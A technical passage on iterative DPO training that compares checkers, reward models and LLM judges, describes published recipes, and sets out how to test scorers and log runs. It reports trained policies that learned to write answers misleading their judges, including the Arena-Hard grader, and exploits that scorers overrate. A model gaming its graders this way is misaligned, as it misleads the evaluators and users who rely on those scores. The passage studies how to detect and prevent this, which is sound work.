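These runs also do not show that the reward model caused the loss in mathematics, because the prompts changed along with the scorer. The chat-only run contained few problems like those in MATH500, and no run used the reward model to score NuminaMath problems. When Prasad and colleagues used ArmoRM to score answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy rose, though by much less than with a checker. The shortage of mathematics prompts may therefore have contributed as much to the loss as the scorer did.

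The training settings differed too. The mathematics run used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and kept refreshing the reference model, while the chat run used 0.01 with a fixed reference and limited answers to 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048. Accuracy fell just as far when chat training followed mathematics training and used the 2,048-token limit, so the shorter limit doesn't explain the loss. The mixed run also used a $\beta$ of 0.01 and kept its accuracy, so the small $\beta$ alone doesn't explain it either.

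These differences complicate routing because a mixed run needs one set of training settings for both kinds of prompt. The balance between the scorers can also shift during training. Suppose a round has 1,000 mathematics prompts and 500 chat prompts, with eight candidates each. If the policy solves each problem half the time, about two-thirds of the pairs come from the checker. Once it solves each problem 95% of the time, only about 40% do, because most mathematics prompts no longer give a pair while nearly every chat prompt still does. A team can keep the balance steady by setting the number of pairs from each scorer instead of the number of prompts.

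### Length and variety drift in opposite directions

In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, answers grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward longer answers. The researchers did not change the training, but selected checkpoints by a length-normalized reward.

In mathematics, the risk was instead that answers would become too short. Early in training, the policy's shorter answers were more likely to be correct than its longer ones, perhaps partly because an answer that reaches the token limit before stating a result always fails. When the reference model stayed fixed, the policy could shorten its answers until they no longer had room for the reasoning, and validation accuracy fell. Faster training raised this risk. In stable runs with a refreshed reference, answers gradually lengthened.

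The mixed run still did well in mathematics with a fixed reference model. The reward model's tendency to lengthen answers may have offset the checker's tendency to shorten them, but Lanchantin and colleagues did not test this. A team that routes prompts should track length separately for each scorer, because opposite drifts could cancel out in an average over all prompts.

The policy's answers in mathematics also became less varied. The entropy of its next-token probabilities fell sharply in the online and semi-online mathematics runs, with both DPO and GRPO, even though average length stayed stable. The offline run showed no measured fall, but the measurement used answers sampled before training, so it could have missed one. Entropy fell less in the chat runs, perhaps because a reward model's scores, unlike a checker's, reflect gradual improvements.

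Low entropy produces fewer preference pairs, because a policy that writes nearly the same solution every time will solve a given problem almost always or almost never. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding an entropy bonus to the loss at several strengths, but found it hard to keep entropy stable.

Two other changes to the mathematics runs made little difference. Averaging the loss over every pairing of a correct and an incorrect answer worked about as well as using one random pair. Adding a chosen-answer term, which had considerably improved Pang and colleagues' results, did not help. The researchers attribute this to the chosen answers losing little probability without it.

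### Adding checks to a reward model's score

RewardAgent, the scorer with which Peng and colleagues improved on ArmoRM's DPO pairs, combines routing with averaging. Its score for an answer is

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is ArmoRM's score, $A_x$ is the set of checks that a language model selects for prompt $x$, and $a_i$ is the result of check $i$. Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ and all the weights $w_i$ to 1.

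The constraint check returns the share of constraints that an answer satisfies, so breaking one of four lowers the score by only 0.25. A fluent answer that breaks one constraint still ranks higher if ArmoRM scores it more than 0.25 above an answer that satisfies all four. If the check returned 1 when every constraint holds and 0 otherwise, breaking any constraint would lower the score by 1.

The factual check gives each answer a 0 or a 1. It verifies only the claims on which two answers differ, which takes far fewer queries than verifying every claim. The evidence can come from a search engine instead of the language model's own knowledge. This check is closer to an LLM judge than to a deterministic checker, and it can be wrong about facts.

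Peng and colleagues measured how much the checks contribute by replacing them with a single grade from the same language model. They also tried an "oracle" version, where they chose the appropriate check for each benchmark themselves. The table gives the share of answer pairs that each version ordered correctly. The first two benchmarks use the chat part of RM-Bench and the knowledge part of JudgeBench. The third has 444 pairs in which one answer breaks at least one constraint.

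| Version | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single grade | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, checks | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, oracle routing | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, single grade | 44.8 | 55.5 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, checks | 66.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, oracle routing | 79.5 | 73.1 | 68.5 |

ArmoRM alone ordered about 63% of the constraint pairs correctly, and adding a general grade from either language model lowered that accuracy. The general grade did help on JudgeBench, where ArmoRM alone scored 51.9%. Adding a second scorer helps only if that scorer is accurate on the kind of prompt in question.

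Routing errors can also greatly reduce accuracy. On JudgeBench, accuracy was 52.9%, close to chance, when the small Llama model chose the checks, and 73.1% when the researchers chose them (oracle routing). The exact size of this gain is doubtful, because it is surprising for the small model to beat the stronger GPT-4o mini's 70.1%, but oracle routing improved every result in the table. A team often knows which dataset each prompt came from, so it can set the route in advance and avoid these errors.

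With GPT-4o mini, adding search results to the factual check lowered accuracy on JudgeBench from 68.2% to 60.7%, perhaps because some of the retrieved text was irrelevant.

### Recipes behind released models

Developers of released models often assign scorers by training stage as well as by prompt. Alibaba has changed these assignments between versions of its Qwen models. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes DPO on ready-made preference data, followed by an online stage in which reward models picked the most and least preferred of several fresh answers for further DPO.

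Five months later, the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) described using DPO mainly for checkable tasks: mathematics, code, instruction following and logical reasoning. These tasks have right answers, but they are hard to identify with a reward model. The team had the fine-tuned model answer new prompts, then checked the answers with answer matching and code execution. Answers that passed became the chosen responses, and those that failed became the rejected ones. About 150,000 pairs remained after further human and automated review, and the team trained on them for one pass.

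In a second stage, the Qwen Team used GRPO with a reward model that assessed truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and bias. They trained the reward model partly on the pairs from the DPO stage. Lanchantin and colleagues also used a reward model after a checker, and it badly damaged their model's performance in mathematics. The Qwen Team's finished 72-billion-parameter model still solved 83.1% of the MATH benchmark, so this order is not always destructive. A reward model trained on checked pairs may do less harm, although the Qwen Team's results don't isolate that effect.

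*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for open models, relied on an LLM judge for nearly all of its DPO data. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded every answer on the four UltraFeedback criteria. The answer with the highest average score was paired with a random lower-scoring answer, which served as the rejected one. The final mixture had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. Training took a single round and was largely off-policy, since most answers came from other models.

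The choice of judge mattered little. Five judges labeled the same answers to 10,000 prompts, and the policies trained on each judge's labels averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 over a set of benchmarks. Labels from GPT-4o led to the highest average and those from Llama-3.1-70B to the lowest, while the much cheaper GPT-4o mini's labels led to 56.9.

The Tulu researchers also tested a gate that took more than 66,000 pairs with checkable constraints and kept only those whose chosen answer passed the constraint programs. About 26,000 pairs remained, so the judge's chosen answer had broken a constraint in roughly 60% of cases. Adding the filtered pairs raised the IFEval score by only 1 point and slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks. The final mixture used unfiltered pairs instead.

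A different set of constraint pairs worked better. GPT-4o relaxed one constraint in a prompt, and an answer to the relaxed version became the rejected answer to the original, so the rejected answer broke a constraint by design. Adding nearly 20,000 such pairs improved IFEval scores significantly. The gate, by contrast, had checked only the chosen answers, so in many of its pairs the rejected answer may have satisfied the constraints too, as with notes A and D in the worked example.

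Tulu 3 left out DPO pairs aimed at mathematics and code because they did not improve either skill and slightly lowered the average score. It instead used verifiable rewards in a separate stage of reinforcement learning.

DPO still has a place in 2026 recipes, often as the stage that improves conversation. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, describe a family of models from the French company Mistral with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The reasoning versions went through four stages after pretraining:

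1. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to write out their reasoning.
2. GRPO trained them on mathematics, code and visual problems with known answers.
3. A second GRPO stage added chat, instruction following and open-ended reasoning. An LLM judge checked each answer against a rubric for the prompt, and the reward was the share of criteria satisfied.
4. Online DPO used a pairwise reward model to compare two answers per prompt, with the reasoning removed so that only the final answers counted.

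The reward model in the last stage returns a probability $q$ that one answer is better, and the loss uses $q$ instead of a hard label. The loss mixes both orders of the pair as CREAM's does, with $q$ in place of the consistency rate. When the reference is a copy of the policy, a pair with $q = 0.95$ starts with a net weight of 0.45, and one with $q = 0.6$ starts with 0.10. Near-ties therefore have little effect, and the builder needs no margin filter. The team also adjusted the reward model's confidence to better calibrate its probabilities.

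Any answer that falls into an infinite loop loses, regardless of its reward model score or how good its opening is. This check is useful for open-ended prompts because it needs no reference answer.

The DPO stage substantially improved the two larger reasoning models' scores on chat benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model did not improve significantly on public benchmarks, but it did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations, so the team released the DPO version. Liu and colleagues describe a simpler post-training process for LLM-jp-4, consisting of supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

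## Testing a scorer before a round and watching it between rounds

A scorer that worked in a published recipe may not work as well for another team, because it was ranking a different policy's answers to different prompts. Within a few days, a team can measure how well the scorer ranks answers from their own policy, before they use it in a round of training. If the loop sends different prompts to different scorers, each scorer needs its own test.

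### The test, step by step

1. Set aside 400 prompts from the mixture that the next round will use, and have the current policy write the usual number of candidates for each.
2. Draw two candidates at random from each prompt, which gives 400 pairs.
3. Have two people who know the subject mark the better answer in each pair, without seeing the scores or each other's labels. A third person settles disagreements.
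4. Run the scorer on the same pairs and count how often it agrees with the labels, over all pairs and then over pairs whose answers are about equally long.
5. Apply the real selection rule to all the candidates, and have people label a sample of the pairs it keeps.
6. For a judge, repeat the verdicts in the same order and in the reversed order. For a checker, read a sample of passes and failures by hand.

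With $n$ pairs and an agreement rate $a$, the 95% interval is roughly

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For 70% agreement on 400 pairs, the margin of error is ±4.5 points. With 100 pairs it would be ±9 points, which is too wide to separate most scorers a team would seriously consider. The margin is also wider for subsets. If 150 of the 400 pairs have answers of similar length, it is ±7.3 points for 70% agreement on those pairs.

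Comparing two scorers on the same pairs is more precise than comparing them on separate sets, because only the pairs where exactly one scorer is right affect the difference. Suppose scorer A is right on 74% of the 400 pairs and scorer B on 70%. If A alone is right on 58 pairs and B alone on 42, the 4-point lead has a margin of error of 4.9 points, so it could be chance. With separate sets of 400 pairs, the margin would be 6.2 points.

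The labels contain mistakes too. If each labeller picks the truly better answer 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two labellers agree on only 74.5% of pairs. A scorer that is right on 80% of pairs would then agree with a single labeller on only 71%, so agreement understates its accuracy. Letting a third person settle disagreements raises the accuracy of the labels from 85% to 94%.

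### Splitting the result by length

Overall agreement can favour the wrong scorer. In this invented example, the labellers preferred the longer answer in 240 of the 400 pairs.

| Measurement | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all 400 pairs | 74% | 70% |
| Agreement where people preferred the longer answer (240) | 87% | 71% |
| Agreement where people preferred the shorter answer (160) | 55% | 68% |
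| Kept pairs in which the chosen answer is longer | 81% | 58% |

Much of Scorer A's lead comes from favouring longer answers, and it does little better than chance when the shorter answer is better. Scorer B is the safer choice for DPO because its errors partly cancel, with about 70 favouring the shorter answer and 51 the longer. A's errors favour the longer answer by 72 to 31, and several rounds would compound that bias.

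The last row needs no human labels, so a team can compute it for every pair in the round. It also shows a length bias that labels on the kept pairs would not show, as in the earlier calculation where the score was quality plus half the length. On random pairs, that scorer picks the better answer every time when it is longer, but only 70% of the time when it is shorter.

Labels on the kept pairs can reveal a different fault. The selection rule picks pairs with wide score gaps, so the scorer should agree with the labels clearly more often on these pairs than on random ones. If it doesn't, its most extreme scores probably reflect mistakes, and a stricter margin filter would make the data worse.

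### Consistency checks for judges

A judge with position bias can have nearly the same accuracy in both answer orders. Whitehouse and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a prompted judge on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. It was right on 54.7% of pairs in one order and 54.1% in the other, but its verdict changed with the order on 44.1% of pairs. If the right answer comes first in about half the pairs, a preference for the first position helps as often as it hurts, so accuracy is similar in both orders. A test for position bias therefore has to count the pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers are swapped.

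Some flips are random, and running the judge twice with the answers in the same order measures how many. If 10% of verdicts change on a repeat and 28% change when the answers swap places, position accounts for most of the flips. Averaging more samples reduces the random part, but correcting the position bias requires judging each pair in both orders.

Changing the judge can also change the direction of its position bias. On JudgeBench, one version of the 8-billion-parameter J1 judge was right on 63.1% of pairs with the responses in the first order and 51.4% in the second. The version trained with a reward for consistent verdicts scored 52.3% and 64.6%. A team that retrains its judge or edits the prompt should repeat the test, because the old correction may no longer work.

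Pointwise judges can't flip, so the team instead records how many pairs get equal grades and how much a grade changes when the judge grades the same answer again. Neither kind of consistency proves accuracy, as the length bias in Qian's essay experiment showed.

### Reading a checker's passes and failures

For a checker, agreement on random pairs is less useful because most pairs contain two passes or two failures. It is better to choose 100 prompts that would give a pair and draw one passing and one failing answer from each, as the builder does. Someone then solves the problem or reads the code and sorts each pair into correctly ordered, both right, both wrong or inverted. Drawing from all the passes in the round instead would give too much weight to easy prompts, where false passes are rare.

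If none of the 100 passing answers is wrong, the true share of wrong answers among those that pass could still be about 3%. If 12 of the 100 failing answers are right, the true share of right answers among those that fail is probably between 6% and 20%. The team should then look for a common cause, such as an answer format that the matcher can't parse. Malik and colleagues checked every mathematics item in their benchmark by hand because automatic answer extraction was too brittle to trust.

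Reading the shortest and strangest passing answers also helps, because a random sample may miss them. One verifier, for example, wrongly accepted a lone "{".

### What public benchmarks can rule out

Public benchmarks are good for making a shortlist. A reward model near the bottom of RewardBench 2 is unlikely to train a good policy, and results by subject can guide the choice for a narrow task. In the best-of-16 experiment by Malik and colleagues, scores on the mathematics part of the benchmark were especially good at predicting how well a reward model picked answers to mathematics and coding problems, but less good at predicting how well it picked answers that follow exact instructions.

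Benchmarks are much less useful for choosing among the scorers that remain. Malik and colleagues say high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of individual users' preferences with the results of PPO training. The rank correlation between reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the policies trained with them was only 0.03 and 0.14 for two of the benchmarks, and 0.37 for the paper's own.

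No public benchmark includes the answers of the policy being trained, the pair builder's selection rule, or the changes that training will cause. The pre-round test covers the first two. A scorer that passes it can still fail later, because the policy will move towards whatever the scorer overrates.

### Why repeated rounds invite over-optimization

Over-optimization means that training keeps raising the scorer's score while real quality stalls or falls. Suppose users like longer answers up to a point, but the scorer likes longer answers without limit. Let $\ell$ be the average length in standard deviations above the starting point, the score be $\ell$, and real quality be $\ell - \ell^2/4$. If each round adds one standard deviation of length, the results are:

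| After round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Real quality | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

For the first two rounds, the scorer's preference for longer answers improves the answers. After that, it makes them worse, while the score keeps rising at the same rate. A test before round one would have found high agreement because longer answers were better at that point.

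DPO's constant $\beta$ is supposed to keep the policy near the reference model, but many loops reset the reference to the latest checkpoint each round. If every round reached the theoretical optimum for the same reward $r$, the policy after $n$ rounds would be

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

which is the optimum of a single round with $\beta/n$. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ thus permit as much drift as one round at 0.033. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the direction of the effect is the same: $\beta$ limits the movement within each round and sets no limit on the total.

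Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for human labels. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label the data for a proxy reward model, then optimized against the proxy and tracked the gold score. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection produced curves of different shapes, and both varied smoothly with the size of the proxy. Many later experiments also use a stronger scorer in place of human raters.

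### Over-optimization in DPO without a reward model

Plain offline DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows a similar decline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. These are old, small models, and each run was a single pass over fixed data. The team tested DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

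As the policies moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. With a small $\beta$, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data. The smallest model declined soonest, and IPO was less prone to decline than the other two methods. A length penalty changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so the policies had overdone other features besides length.

The win rates fitted a formula that earlier work had used for RLHF:

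$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference's, and $\alpha$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The peak is at $d^* = e^{\alpha/b - 1}$, and at a distance of $x$ times $d^*$, a fraction $x(1 - \ln x)$ of the peak value remains. Stopping at half the best distance keeps 85% of the peak value, while going to twice the best distance keeps 61%. A quadratic in $d$ fitted the data about equally well. If it also starts at zero, the figures are 75% and 0%. Under either curve, stopping too early loses less than stopping too late by the same factor.

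Training loss and the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward on preference pairs are the easiest numbers to read off a DPO run, but they did not help to find the peak. Among models of the same size, neither had a clear relationship with the win rate, so a falling loss is not a reason to continue.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that appear in no pair. Suppose there are three possible answers and the data contain two contradictory pairs, one with $y_1$ preferred to $y_2$ and the other with the reverse. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy can therefore minimize the loss by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving each almost nothing and putting the rest on $y_3$, which appears in neither pair.

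Iterative DPO has a partial remedy that offline DPO lacks. If probability moves to $y_3$, the policy will produce $y_3$ in the next round, and the scorer will grade it. But $y_3$ may be unlike anything in the scorer's training data or the pre-round test, and the remedy then depends on the scorer where it is least reliable.

### High win rates and lost ability

*Random Is Hard to Beat* offers more recent evidence, from online DPO. The same scorer labelled each policy's training pairs and determined its win rate, so the win rate can be compared with the independent benchmark results. With the weak DeBERTa reward model on harmlessness prompts, win rates were often above 90%, while benchmark accuracy could fall by more than 10 points. Stronger scorers gave a milder trade-off on those prompts, but not on the UltraFeedback prompts.

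The clearest case is Qwen3-1.7B. DeBERTa, the training scorer, gave it an average win rate of 97.9% even though its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. Both results varied little across the three seeds.

The larger average losses probably come from occasional collapses. Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.5 points on average, and its win rate averaged 73.7% with a very large spread. These figures would fit one collapsed run that won only 29% of comparisons and two that each won about 96%. If that is what happened, the worst run did show up in the scorer's own win rate.

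A scorer can't be relied on to detect damage to the policy it trains. In three runs that trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback prompts with the strong Skywork reward model, win rates averaged 53% and varied so little that every run must have won at least 48%. But benchmark results varied so widely that at least one of those runs must have lost more than 19 points. Skywork rated that damaged policy about equal to the model it started from.

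A high win rate can also occur when training improves the policy. On helpfulness prompts, policies trained with DeBERTa reached win rates of 89% to 96%, and their benchmark accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.2 points. The harmful runs used the same scorer and policies, so only the independent benchmarks could show the difference between the two outcomes.

Simple logging would have caught some of the failures early. In the Gemma-2B run that ended in empty answers, average length had more than halved by step 100, and 10 of 16 sampled answers were empty by step 200. Reading a few answers would have caught another failure, in which a collapsed Llama policy wrote about a rigged election when asked what naphthalene does.

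### When agreement did not predict the result of training

Liu and colleagues' GRPO experiments, in which they distilled gpt-oss-120b into smaller judges, are also the most direct test of whether a judge's agreement predicts its value in training. For each small judge, the table shows its agreement with the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, on 738 held-out examples and the grades gpt-oss-120b gave to the policies trained with that small judge.

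| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's grades as training continued |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
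| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, multiplied by 100. Training with the judge that had the highest agreement produced policies that the reference judge eventually marked down. The 4-billion-parameter judge with distilled reasoning scored 85.9 and the 8-billion-parameter judge without distillation scored 86.0, yet training with them had opposite results. The 738 examples came from a fixed public dataset, and the policies later wrote answers unlike those in it.

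A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and the reference judge's grades declined in the same way each time.

The rising grades in the last two rows were also a bad sign, because those policies had learned to write answers that misled the judges instead of helping the user. Such answers also misled GPT-4.1, which grades Arena-Hard. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on the benchmark's creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, within two points of OpenAI's much stronger o3 on both.

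Comparing the training judge with a stronger judge would therefore have exposed the first four judges but not the last two. The judges' instructions already included a warning about answers written to win a high score, and extra warnings did not help. Two signs were visible without another judge. The grades rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, and all 100 answers the researchers read by hand used the same tactic.

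### What to log each round

After each round, the policy should answer the same few hundred held-out prompts with the same sampling settings, so that changes in the results come from the policy. The team compares the answers with those from the starting model and the previous round. It also logs statistics on the preference pairs.

| What to log | Warning | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Length gap between chosen and rejected answers | The chosen answer is longer, or shorter, in most pairs, and average length follows | The scorer favours length, or one kind of prompt dominates the pairs |
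| Tie or skip rate | Fewer prompts give a pair | The candidates have become too alike, or the prompts too easy or too hard |
| Margin | A sudden rise, or a steady fall | Some candidates have a feature the scorer overrates, or the candidates have converged |
| Score from an unrelated scorer | It stalls or falls while the training scorer's score rises | Over-optimization |
| Capability benchmarks | A fall larger than sampling error | The policy is losing skills that the scorer doesn't measure |
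| Human spot checks | The same odd habit in several answers | The policy has found something that judges reward and users don't want |

A checker's skip rate is more useful when split into prompts where every candidate passes and prompts where every candidate fails. A rise in all-pass prompts usually means progress, while a rise in all-fail prompts means that the policy is getting worse or the checker has broken. With a pairwise judge, increases in the share of flipped verdicts can be tracked instead of the tie rate.

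A sudden rise in the margin deserves attention because an exploit often appears in only some of the candidates at first. Those candidates score far above the rest, so best-against-worst selection picks them. Once all the candidates have the exploit, the margin shrinks again and no longer reveals it. Reading the 20 pairs with the widest margins is a quick way to find an exploit while it is still rare.

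The unrelated scorer should come from a different model family and, if possible, be trained on different data. It should not be used to label pairs. Choosing the best of many checkpoints by its score also optimizes against it to some extent, so a team that does this should keep a third scorer, or human raters, for the final comparison.

Sampling error determines the smallest change worth acting on. In 300 comparisons, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by 5.7 points either way, so a policy that had improved slightly could easily score 47% against the previous round. A score of 50% on MATH500 has a standard error of 2.2 points. If a benchmark score falls by an amount near the error, evaluating on more problems takes far less compute than training another round in response to a false alarm.

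Human reading can be brief and still effective. A random sample of 30 answers has a 96% chance of including at least one with a habit that appears in 10% of answers. For a habit that appears in 2% of answers, the chance is only 45%, and reaching 95% takes about 150 answers. Readers should see the prompts and answers without scores, because a high score makes a strange answer look more acceptable.

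### When to stop, change the scorer or go back

None of these experiments tested a stopping rule, so the following rules rest on the failures they recorded and on sampling error.

A run should stop when a round brings no clear gain on the unrelated scorer and human raters see no improvement, even if the training scorer's score is still rising. If two neighbouring checkpoints look about equally good, the earlier one is safer, because in the curves fitted to offline DPO, overshooting the best distance loses more than stopping short of it by the same factor. In a domain with a checker, a run can also end because too few prompts still give a pair, and harder prompts may then help more than another scorer.

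**Changing the scorer** makes sense when the policy is still sound but the new pairs are bad. A team can check the pairs by repeating the pre-round test on fresh candidates. A hundred pairs can reveal a large drop in agreement, such as from 75% to 55%, but not a drop of 5 points. The selection rule may be at fault, so the team should first try a length correction or a different filter on the existing scores, which takes minutes. A replacement scorer needs the full test, plus some pairs in which one answer has the feature that the old scorer wrongly rewarded.

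When the policy itself has the fault, the team should **return to the last checkpoint without it** and discard the pairs made since, because their chosen answers may contain early forms of it. A better scorer can't repair a habit that all eight candidates share, because both answers in every pair have it and DPO learns nothing about it. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is only possible if the loop saves several within each round. In the Gemma-2B run, the policy went from mostly normal answers to mostly empty ones in 100 steps.

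When a run suddenly collapses, rerunning the round from the same checkpoint with a different random seed can help show whether the scorer is responsible, because one run can collapse while others with the same scorer train normally. If the second run trains normally, lowering the learning rate may be enough to fix the problem. If it collapses in the same way, the pairs are the more likely cause.
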